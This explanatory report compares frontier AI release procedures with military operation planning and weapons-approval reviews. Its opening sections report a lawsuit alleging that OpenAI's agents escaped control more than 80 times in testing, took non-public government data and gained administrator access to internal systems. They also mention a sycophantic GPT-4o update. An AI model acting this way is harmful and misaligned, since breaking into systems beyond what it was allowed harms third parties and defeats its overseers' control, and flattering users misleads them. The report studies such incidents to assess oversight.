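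This is the only case here in which a developer reportedly cancelled a planned public release because of its own tests. The cancellation would fit OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let behavioural problems block a launch, though no public evidence connects the two. OpenAI made the decision while regulators and journalists were examining its agents' break-ins, so its procedure may have mattered less than the prospect of another scandal.

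### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His case is mostly about testing, which took place before any release procedure came into play. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its work and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people.

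Bonta says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The figure comes from OpenAI's reports to his office and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. He alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he also alleges that the company kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. He will have to prove this last claim and show that OpenAI's public promises were deceptive.

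OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since the attack OpenAI had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on either side's claim.

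The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations in other ways. The state's demands that OpenAI change how it tests its models and hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct are more serious threats. A court order to change the testing would, in effect, set part of OpenAI's release procedure.

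### The cases side by side

| Release | Was the criterion written beforehand? | Could a reviewer block? | Was an override recorded? | Did the procedure change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Yes, the joint board had to review it | On paper | None known | No, Microsoft went ahead |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Yes, but people disagreed about whether it applied | On paper | No written exemption known | Disputed |
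| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not for sycophancy | No | Only afterwards, in a public post | No, OpenAI withdrew it after release |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, though Anthropic revised the security standard eight days earlier | The Responsible Scaling Officer, perhaps | None known | Yes, stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No threshold for hacking | The Responsible Scaling Officer, perhaps | None needed | No, Anthropic did more than its policy required |
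| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The threshold, but not the safeguards | A board committee could delay | None known | Yes, a delay and restricted functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | A board committee could delay | None known | OpenAI held it back, but the procedure's part is unclear |

The clearest pattern, shown in the fourth column, is the lack of recorded overrides. OpenAI's post about GPT-4o comes closest, but it appeared only after the update had failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies almost never overrule their reviewers or don't disclose it when they do.

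The later releases in the table went better than the earlier ones, but seven cases are very weak evidence of progress. If Opus 4 and both Astra models count as successes for the procedure, three successes out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10 and 82 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. They are far from random. The early cases are public because of a chief executive's firing and a lawsuit, while the later ones come largely from the companies' own announcements, which feature decisions they are proud of. Routine releases, which would also show whether a procedure works, hardly appear at all. OpenAI takes up most of the table partly because a court forced its former executives to testify, and Anthropic's former executives might give similar accounts under oath.

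No one knows what would have happened without the procedures. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no rule required it to, so the company might well have protected Opus 4 even without a rule.

### Ways around a procedure

The cases are more useful for finding weak points. Nobody has to defeat a procedure openly if there is a way to avoid it.

A company can avoid its release procedure by claiming that it doesn't apply. GPT-4 Turbo is a disputed example, and GPT-4.1 is a milder one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. When security researchers raised concerns, the company pointed to the limited scope of its framework, CyberScoop reports. It also cited a 2023 statement limiting its commitments to models more powerful than the industry's frontier. OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4.1. But the company makes this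 judgement before it runs the full tests that could prove it wrong, and the people who make it may be the ones who want to launch the model.

Advocates can also influence the choice of measurement. Astra's result on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which had a threshold of 80 per cent, depended on how the company counted refusals to answer. Astra scored 63 per cent if refusals counted as failures and 90 per cent if they counted as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, reasoning that a refusal can hide knowledge, and so found Astra above the threshold on three of four tests, instead of the two that raw scores would have given. The company had used the same method in earlier system cards, so it could not have chosen the method to suit Astra. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI relied on users' approval, a measure that favoured the sycophancy it needed to detect.

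Deadlines work more simply, by leaving testers too little time. Before the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's safety testers had about a week, and employees received invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun, according to a press investigation carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Its representative said that top executives fully supported the team and had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. That fallback was a sensible precaution because it made a bad result less disruptive, which reduced the pressure on testers not to find one. The AI Security Institute's unfinished work on Astra suggests that the shortage of time has since spread to outside testers.

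Finally, a company can change the rule. Anthropic did so shortly before Opus 4, and OpenAI wrote its safeguards for Critical models while it was preparing to release one. Around the same time, OpenAI replaced two of its biology tests with three new ones, whose pass marks it called preliminary. It says it had begun replacing the tests before it tested Astra. The change probably made no difference, because Astra missed the new marks by a wide margin. For instance, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, where the pass mark was 0.60. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the two retired tests, so readers could check that the model fell short of the old marks too.

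## How do armed forces plan and choose an operation?

Armies plan operations using written procedures, which psychologists have compared with quicker methods. The US Army uses the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), seven steps by which a staff prepares options and a commander chooses one. The staff are the officers who work for the commander on subjects such as intelligence, operations and supply. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* quotes the Army's definition of the process, which involves developing several courses of action, comparing them and selecting the best. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, detailed enough to compare with others.

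### The seven steps

The Army describes the process in Field Manual 5-0, which it reissued in November 2024. The chief of staff, or the executive officer in a smaller unit, manages the staff's work throughout.

| Step | Main input | Main product | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from above, or a task the commander expects | Initial guidance, a timetable, a warning order | Commander and chief of staff |
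| 2. Mission analysis | The higher order, intelligence, the initial guidance | Mission statement, commander's intent, planning guidance, criteria for comparing plans | Staff, with the commander's approval |
| 3. Course-of-action development | The products of step 2 | Several plans, each with a sketch and a written statement | Planning staff, often led by the operations officer |
| 4. Analysis by war-gaming | The plans and the enemy's likely actions | Improved plans, with a record of their strengths and weaknesses | Chief of staff |
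| 5. Comparison | The war-game results and the criteria | A recommendation | Staff, led by the chief of staff |
| 6. Approval | The recommendation | A chosen plan and final guidance | Commander |
| 7. Orders production | The chosen plan | A written order | Staff, with the commander's approval |

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to capture a bridge within 48 hours so that the rest of the division can cross a river. The brigade commander gives initial guidance, and the staff warns the battalions so that they can start preparing. Under a common Army rule, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning. Here that means 16 hours, which leaves the battalions 32.

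In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, including tasks it does not mention. If the order is to capture a bridge, for example, preventing the enemy from demolishing it is an implied task. The staff also lists its assumptions and limits, and proposes weighted criteria for comparing plans. The commander can change the criteria and weights before approving them. The Army wants the criteria settled at this stage to remove one source of bias from the later comparison.

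The staff then develops its plans, each of which must pass five tests:

- **Feasible:** the brigade can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has.
- **Acceptable:** the likely gain justifies the cost and the risk.
- **Suitable:** it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent and guidance.
- **Distinguishable:** it differs significantly from the other plans, for example in where the main attack falls.
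- **Complete:** it covers the whole operation, including supporting units and supplies.

War-gaming tests a plan by playing through action, enemy reaction and counteraction. The operations officer usually plays the brigade's own side and the intelligence officer plays the enemy. In the example, the operations officer sends tanks towards the bridge, and the intelligence officer has the enemy destroy part of it. The operations officer calls for bridging equipment, but the supply officer says it is six hours behind the tanks. The staff might then move the equipment forward in the column, or find that the plan no longer meets the deadline.

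A staff without time to play the whole operation can divide the ground into belts, follow one line of advance from start to finish, or study a single critical area such as the bridge. The Army tells staffs to record each plan's advantages as they appear, but not to compare the plans until the war game is over. It also tells them not to let their sense of what the commander wants affect the results.

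The staff then scores the plans and recommends one. The commander can accept it, modify it or reject every plan, in which case the staff has to start again. The commander also decides how much risk to take.

Other armies use much the same steps. *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics* finds that staffs in different countries all clarify the mission, assess the situation, develop and compare several plans, select one and write orders. NATO's process for large joint operations is similar, though the dissertation *Military Operations Planning and Methodology* finds a contradiction in how two NATO planning documents describe the method. The British Army's Combat Estimate has seven questions. The first two cover the situation and the mission, and at the third the commander decides what effects the force needs to achieve. The staff then works out where, when and with what resources to achieve them.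 A British commander therefore tends to shape the plan earlier than the American diagram suggests.

### What the order is meant to prevent

The military decision-making process (MDMP) requires a staff to study the problem before proposing solutions, develop more than one plan, and test each against the enemy's possible responses. Without a fixed order, the staff might settle on the first plan someone proposes and spend the remaining time improving it. If everyone follows the manual, the staff also sets the criteria for judging the plans before comparing them, as forced sequencing requires.

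The order of the steps does less to limit the commander's own influence. A commander who says in the initial guidance that speed matters most favours some plans over others from the start. The test of suitability then excludes plans that don't fit the guidance, and the commander approves the weights. When time is short, the commander can tell the staff to develop only one plan. The Army wants commanders to have this influence because they are responsible for the result. But a staff that follows every step perfectly may still only be working out the details of what the commander wanted at the start.

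A staff can also decide early and write the other plans only as decoys. John Schmitt, a former US Marine Corps officer, recalls in ShadowBox Training's *RPD* that by an unwritten rule his colleagues presented their preferred plan as the middle option. Once, the battalion commander chose the outlandish option because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did badly in that day's field exercise. The distinguishability test doesn't catch decoys, since an absurd plan is easy to distinguish from a sensible one. The feasibility and acceptability tests should catch them, but the officers who wrote the decoys often apply those tests themselves.

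Comparing several real plans won't expose a mistake they all share. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in a 2015 handbook on the MDMP that errors made early become more serious as planning continues. If the brigade's staff wrongly assumes in step 2 that the bridge can carry tanks, every plan may depend on that assumption.

### A decision matrix

Staffs often compare plans with a decision matrix, a table in which they score each plan on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. In this example, under plan A, two columns race to the bridge along open roads. Under plan B, the whole brigade moves along a single wooded route, which is slower but safer and easier to organise. Higher scores are better, and all the numbers are invented.

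| Criterion | Weight | Plan A's score | Plan B's score | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Protection | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 12 |

Plan A wins by 13 to 12. If the staff raises the weight of protection from 2 to 3, B wins by 15 to 14, even though the staff has learned nothing new about either plan. If *w* is the weight of protection, A scores 11 + *w* and B scores 6 + 3*w*, so B wins when *w* is above 2.5.

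Once the scores are known, a supporter of B can make it win by arguing that protecting soldiers matters as much as speed. It is harder to tell which weights would favor B before the plans are scored, and harder still before they exist, so it makes sense to set the weights during mission analysis.

The staff has to fix the list of criteria as well as the weights, because adding a criterion later can change the result. Suppose someone adds surprise as a criterion, with a weight of 1, and scores A at 1 and B at 3. B now wins by 15 to 14, even though the original weights have not changed.

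The scores can also hide how large the differences are. A score of 3 against 1 for speed might mean that A arrives two hours before B, or twenty. To address this, the Army asks staffs to define each criterion with a unit of measurement and a benchmark, such as reaching the bridge within 24 hours. It also warns them not to treat the totals as objective measurements, and suggests that comparing the plans one criterion at a time is probably more useful. If the totals differ by only one point, the commander would learn more by asking whether the extra speed justifies the exposure.

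Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the US military measured progress in the Vietnam War by the number of enemy dead, and how units exaggerated their figures to please their superiors. He cites research by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered this measure effective. A staff that knows which plan its commander prefers has a similar reason to adjust its scores, and fixing the weights beforehand won't prevent that.

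### Commanders who recognise a plan

The psychologist Gary Klein has been the best-known critic of planning by comparing options. In *Strategies of Decision Making*, Klein (1989) argued that military decision-makers relied too heavily on analytical methods, which harmed training and the tools meant to help them. His research had begun with firefighters. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) reports that the first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions", and claimed just to follow protocol.

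Klein proposed that experienced people recognise the kind of situation they are in, which brings a workable action to mind. They imagine carrying it out, then go ahead if they foresee no serious problem. Otherwise they change the action or try another. He called this recognition-primed decision-making. In a 1986 study by Klein and his colleagues, fire commanders used some form of it in about four-fifths of 156 decisions and seldom compared options side by side. Klein (2008) recalls that other researchers independently found that people were not generating and comparing options.

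Officers seem to behave similarly. In Kardos and Chapman's *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, two military and three civilian teams planned under time pressure in January 2001 and then fought a computer war game. Their behaviour was closer to planning by recognition than to the Australian military's official method. With only five teams, three of which had no military training, the result is weak evidence of how often officers plan this way.

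None of this shows that recognition produces better plans. People may skip a step because it is useless or because it is tiring. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Klein and his colleagues found that the first move skilled chess players thought of was usually a good one. In later research, when skilled handball players gave up their first option for a later one, the later one tended to be worse. But chess and handball players get thousands of chances to learn, with quick feedback, while an officer may never have commanded in a real battle.

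Klein came to accept a limit of this kind. He and Daniel Kahneman, whose method for delaying intuition was covered earlier, started from opposite views but largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn it. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold.

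### The Swedish experiments

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, tested the alternative more directly. He told the Swedish Defence University in *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021) that as a young officer he could never finish planning in time with the methods he had learned.

The traditional Swedish planning method had 21 steps, in five main stages, before anyone wrote orders. Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, explains that officers had to develop at least two possible enemy actions and three fairly detailed plans of their own, then score the plans. He objected that they spent too little time understanding the situation and too much on plans that could not capture how the two sides would react to each other in a real battle.

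His own method, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), is organised around three questions: what must the unit accomplish, how can it do so, and how shall it do so? Planners first picture the result they want. Next they assess the situation, sketch some rough options and define criteria for success. They then develop one credible plan, war-game it, fix its faults and decide. They can go back to an earlier step at any time. They aim to find a good enough plan quickly, whereas planners using the traditional method look for the best plan available.

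*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared the model (PUT) with the traditional method. Officers using PUT decided significantly faster in both. The average quality of their plans was the same in the first experiment and higher in the second. They were more confident in their decisions and felt less time pressure, but physical and psychological arousal did not differ between the methods. The officers rated PUT much more suitable for realistic conditions, at 5.1 compared with 2.7 for the traditional method.

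In a comparison of division-level planning groups, the recognition-based method increased the pace of planning by about 20 per cent. It also produced plans that were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation than the traditional plans, which stuck more closely to the standard solutions in doctrine.

These are the best results on the question, because officers planned with both kinds of method and the researchers measured the quality of the plans as well as the officers' opinions. But Thunholm was testing a method he had invented, and his summary gives no sample sizes. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so it is hard to judge how much a finding of equal quality means. The extra confidence also has a downside, since officers in the first experiment were more confident in plans that were no better.

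He also found that 90 per cent of participants had committed themselves to a course of action before the point prescribed in the model, which raises doubts about whether any sequence of steps can control when people decide. An officer can complete the comparison on paper long after making up his mind. If this is common, a staff needs to do more than put its steps in the right order. It could, for instance, have different people develop the rival plans, so that someone has a reason to make each one work.

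A later Norwegian trial is harder to interpret because only one team used each method, so any difference in results could have come from the people or the method. In June 2025, three teams of master's students at the Norwegian Defence University College planned the same operation, according to Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025). One team used the traditional NATO method, the second used the same method with AI tools, and the third used AI with an approach based on systems thinking and design. The Swedish university reported that AI could increase creativity and reduce mental workload, though users needed some technical understanding.

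### The trial at Fort Leavenworth

Klein and Schmitt developed a similar method for American forces, called the Recognitional Planning Model. The commander identifies a preferred course of action at the start, alone or with a few colleagues, and the staff tests it, adds detail and war-games it. If the staff finds an option that seems clearly better, it compares the two by imagining what would happen under each, without a table of scores. The method removes the MDMP's separate comparison and approval steps and lets the staff begin writing orders much earlier. If the commander doesn't recognise the situation, the staff can do a longer analysis and suggest a plan.

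In 2003 an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried the method for two weeks with one brigade staff, assembled from retired senior officers and serving officers. The staff trained for two days, practised, and then spent five days on a fictional conflict around the Caspian Sea. They planned three variations of an attack and then a stability and support mission. Researchers watched them, gave them questionnaires and interviewed the key participants.

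The officers learned the method easily, and many felt they were doing what they had always done. They estimated that it took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP. When a new order forced drastic changes, they replanned without the usual reluctance to give up work they had already done. They also complained that they tended to rush the mission analysis because they wanted to start on the plan, which the MDMP's sequence of steps is supposed to prevent. Some worried about what would happen if the commander was busy or distracted, so the researchers ran one round with the deputy commander in charge.

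The most popular addition was the "PreMortem", in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and look for the reasons. It was optional, but the staff insisted on doing it in every round and moved it earlier each time. So even experienced officers who liked relying on recognition wanted an organised way to look for flaws in their own plan.

The trial is a weak test of which method works better. No second staff used the MDMP on the same missions, so the 30 per cent saving is an impression. The researchers reported no independent measure of the plans' quality, and the people who wrote up the results included Klein, Schmitt and Thunholm, who had developed the rival methods. The trial does show that an experienced staff can use the approach after a few days' training.

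### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Researchers have run more controlled tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a stepwise method for intelligence analysts. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed it to stop analysts from favouring their first explanation. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits every hypothesis. The analyst gives most weight to evidence that counts against a hypothesis.

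Suppose a neighbouring country moves troops to the border, and the hypotheses are an exercise and an invasion. The troop movements fit both, so they don't help decide between them. Large deliveries of blood to field hospitals fit an invasion much better. An analyst who already believed in an invasion might have counted the troop movements as evidence for it, and the table is meant to expose that mistake.

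Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have had disappointing results. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis. Whitesmith (2019) found no statistically significant evidence that it reduced either confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

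Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, asked working analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of several fictional tribes, a problem with a calculable correct answer. Analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts without a special method. In a related study of 50 analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found mixed evidence on bias and noticed that trained analysts did not follow all the steps.

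Mandel and his colleagues got much better results with a simple calculation. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. The gain came from combining separate judgements, much as one would expect from the statistics of independent reviewers.

ACH helps people decide what is true, while the MDMP helps a military staff decide what to do. ACH's track record is still a warning against relying on a table to remove bias, because analysts can fill in every cell and then combine the evidence badly. However, the experiments are fairly small and mostly involve people who were recently trained, so ACH might help more in a team with years of practice, or by leaving a record that others can check.

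### Training and coordinating a staff

Defenders of the MDMP answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that choosing the best plan is only one of its purposes. Thunholm wanted to replace the Swedish method, but his 2000 paper lists two other purposes. A planning method is a checklist that preserves earlier experience, and it lets any trained officer join an unfamiliar staff and understand what everyone is doing. Even a commander who recognises a good plan in a minute still has to get many specialists to carry it out together. Thunholm cites a historian's count that a German division had about 40 kinds of military specialist in 1939 and about 900 by the mid-1980s.

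Scott (2024) writes in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* that when a battalion's staff is too inexperienced to use the MDMP properly, one planner tends to do most of the work and concentrate on troop movement, with only modest and poorly coordinated contributions on everything else. In the bridge example, that planner might produce an excellent route for the tanks but forget the bridging equipment. If the staff go through the steps together, the supply officer has several chances to notice the omission.

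People who plan an operation also learn about it. Thunholm's paper cites research by Schmitt and Klein that found a plan's main ideas could get lost when one group wrote it and another carried it out. Planning may still help the officers who did it even if the battle makes the plan obsolete within an hour, because they already know the ground, the enemy's options and one another's problems.

The defence justifies having a shared procedure better than it justifies comparing three plans. PUT and the Recognitional Planning Model also give a staff common steps, and both include war-gaming, in which officers from different branches meet and find conflicts. To justify the extra plans, the Army would need evidence that developing them improves the final choice, or that the rejected plans are useful later, for example when the enemy does something unexpected. The planning experiments provide little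 support for the first claim and did not really test the second.

The US Army's handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* calls the MDMP a "proven process". The Army published it in 2023 because units were doing the process badly at its training centres, and it says the method needs an involved commander and a staff that has mastered it. That may well be true, but it makes the claim that the process is proven hard to test, because anyone can blame a bad plan on a staff that followed the steps poorly. A fair test would give equally well-trained staffs the same mission and have some develop three plans while others put the same hours into one.

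Experience probably matters more than either side's general arguments. A commander with twenty years of relevant exercises can recognise more patterns than a new lieutenant. Hammel, in *The 7-Step Model*, a 2004 paper from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, recommends teaching junior leaders the seven steps and adding recognitional planning to doctrine alongside them. Sweden also has a rough division of labour between the methods. By 2006 PUT was the only tactical method its defence college taught to army and navy officers, but Wallin writes in *Rethinking Military Planning* that Swedish forces use it mainly at the lower tactical levels, where decisions are quicker and involve fewer people.

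## How does approving a model compare with military planning?

A brigade commander ordered to take a bridge decides how to take it, because someone more senior has already decided on the attack, whereas the executives of an AI company have to decide whether to release a model at all. There seems to be no published study directly comparing these decisions, so the comparison is by analogy. The approval of new weapons is a closer match, because officials can also refuse.

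| | Releasing a frontier model | Planning an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to release the model, to whom and how | Which plan to follow for a mission already ordered |
| Options | Usually one proposal | Usually two or three plans |
| Time | Weeks or months | Hours or days |
| Opponent | Unknown misusers, and possibly the model itself | An enemy force that the staff studies |
| Who decides | Senior executives | The commander |
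| Who bears the harm | Mostly the public | Soldiers on both sides, and civilians |
| Reversibility | High for hosted access, none for published weights | The commander can halt the attack but can't undo the casualties |
| What people learn afterwards | Often little, since misuse can go unnoticed | Whether the plan worked, but not whether another would have worked better |

An army staff knows its mission, so it can concentrate on developing alternative plans. A release team more often brings executives one proposal to accept, restrict or turn down. If nobody has worked out the alternatives, the executives can only compare the proposal with a vague idea of not launching. The proposal will usually look better because it has a date, a budget and a list of customers.

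Developers also have more time than a brigade, and they mostly set their own deadlines. The enemy may blow up the bridge if the brigade waits, but a developer can still release a model after a six-week delay, even if a competitor has taken some of the customers. Developers therefore have less excuse for skipping steps.

A brigade's intelligence officer studies one enemy, whose equipment and habits are partly known. A developer can't list the people who might misuse its model, and those people have months to experiment and copy one another. A commander is responsible for many of the people the plan puts at risk, but most of the people who could be harmed by a model's misuse have no connection with the developer and no say in the release.

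A developer can normally shut off hosted access within hours, but the US government wants to limit that power over the systems it uses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A developer that accepts such a term from an agency should treat its release to that agency as close to permanent.

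A brigade fighting for a bridge knows by evening whether it holds it, but a developer that hears of no misuse for six months can't tell whether its safeguards worked, nobody tried to misuse the model, or nobody noticed the misuse. Armed forces have the same difficulty with their own AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials working on military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

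### Approving a new weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of such a weapon, which starts after prototyping, and again from three senior officials before the weapon enters operational use.

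| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the same vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and instructions allow this |
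| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in how and where troops use the weapon |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

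At the first review, the officials also check that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its operators intend, and to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. At the second, they check that trained operators can easily understand the controls and switch off the weapon's functions.

AI developers could learn from the early review, which lets officials stop a weapon before the department has spent most of the money and before a programme depends on it. A comparable review of a frontier model would come before its largest training run. Most release procedures start later, when the company already has a finished model it wants to sell.

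Any one of the three reviewers can block the weapon. Suppose each would approve an unsafe weapon 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, all three would approve an unsafe weapon only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), but they would approve a safe one only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). In practice the protection is weaker, because the reviewers rely on the same working group and much of the same evidence.

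The criteria contain no numbers. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the reviewers have about as much discretion as the executives of an AI company. Listing the criteria can still make approval easier. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 thought the new text gave project managers a green light, since they now knew what they had to satisfy.

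Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles or drones. War on the Rocks explains that such defences have existed for decades and that the ordinary reviews are good enough for them. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities altogether. The procedure that otherwise looks most relevant therefore doesn't cover the military system most like GPT-6 Astra, an AI agent that breaks into computers by itself.

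If a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, it needs both reviews again. Developers could use almost the same list to decide when a new version of a model, or a new set of tools for it, needs another approval.

When military need is urgent, any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, calls this a significant loophole. Congress has since narrowed it a little. According to AGORA, the department must now tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. AI companies have no comparable duty to tell an outside body when they override their own procedure.

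There is little evidence of how well the senior review works. In 2019, seven years after it began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon met the conditions or the department had waived the review. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had completed it. The directive is a useful model for writing a procedure, but there is no public record of it stopping a weapon.

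### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For example, government lawyers might ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets and whether it causes needless suffering. They can also find it lawful only under certain conditions, such as use far from towns.

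The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. American forces review new weapons under their own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires the lawyers to consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

The review under Article 36 has two weaknesses that also affect release procedures. First, each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not require the state to disclose the result. Second, the lawyers assess only whether the weapon can be used lawfully, so they could approve a rifle that often jams or a weapon that would start a dangerous arms race.

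A similar legal test for frontier models would stop very few releases, because nearly every model has lawful uses. Conditional approval is the more useful part of the military test. Lawyers can approve a weapon for particular uses, and they have to review it again if the army later wants to use it differently.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June, Trump signed NSPM-11, which ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The criteria described above come from the 2023 text. *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly revision makes sense for a fast-moving technology. But Trump also told agencies in the memorandum to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so officials could use each revision to loosen the criteria.

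Military doctrine may also make the senior review more important. The armed forces revised their targeting guidance in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Reviewers must also check that a weapon with AI is consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, which is well behind schedule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

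The burden of proof has shifted most for defences against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that a requester who gets no response within 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

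These rules may suit a base that drones could attack tomorrow. In an AI company, they would give advocates of release a large advantage, because a reviewer with a vague but justified worry would find it easier to approve the model than to write a refusal. A fairer rule would require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals. A cautious developer could still borrow one idea from Hegseth's memo and give time-limited approval when tests show a low or manageable risk.

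Congress may put some of the rules on autonomous weapons into law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* to set requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on the subject. But by mid-November the Senate had not taken up its annual defence policy bill, the usual route for such rules, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

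### One release as three courses of action

To see what military planning could add, suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The model scored just below the company's threshold for hacking, but the testers had only ten days. The chief executive asks three people each to write a complete plan:

- **Public release:** anyone who pays can use the model through a filtered service.
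- **Staged release:** 200 vetted security organisations use it for six weeks, and then the company decides whether to admit more customers.
- **Six-week hold:** nobody outside gets access. Staff run longer tests, improve the filters and tell software makers about the flaws the model has found.

The company then war-games each plan, with one team playing the misusers and another playing the company.

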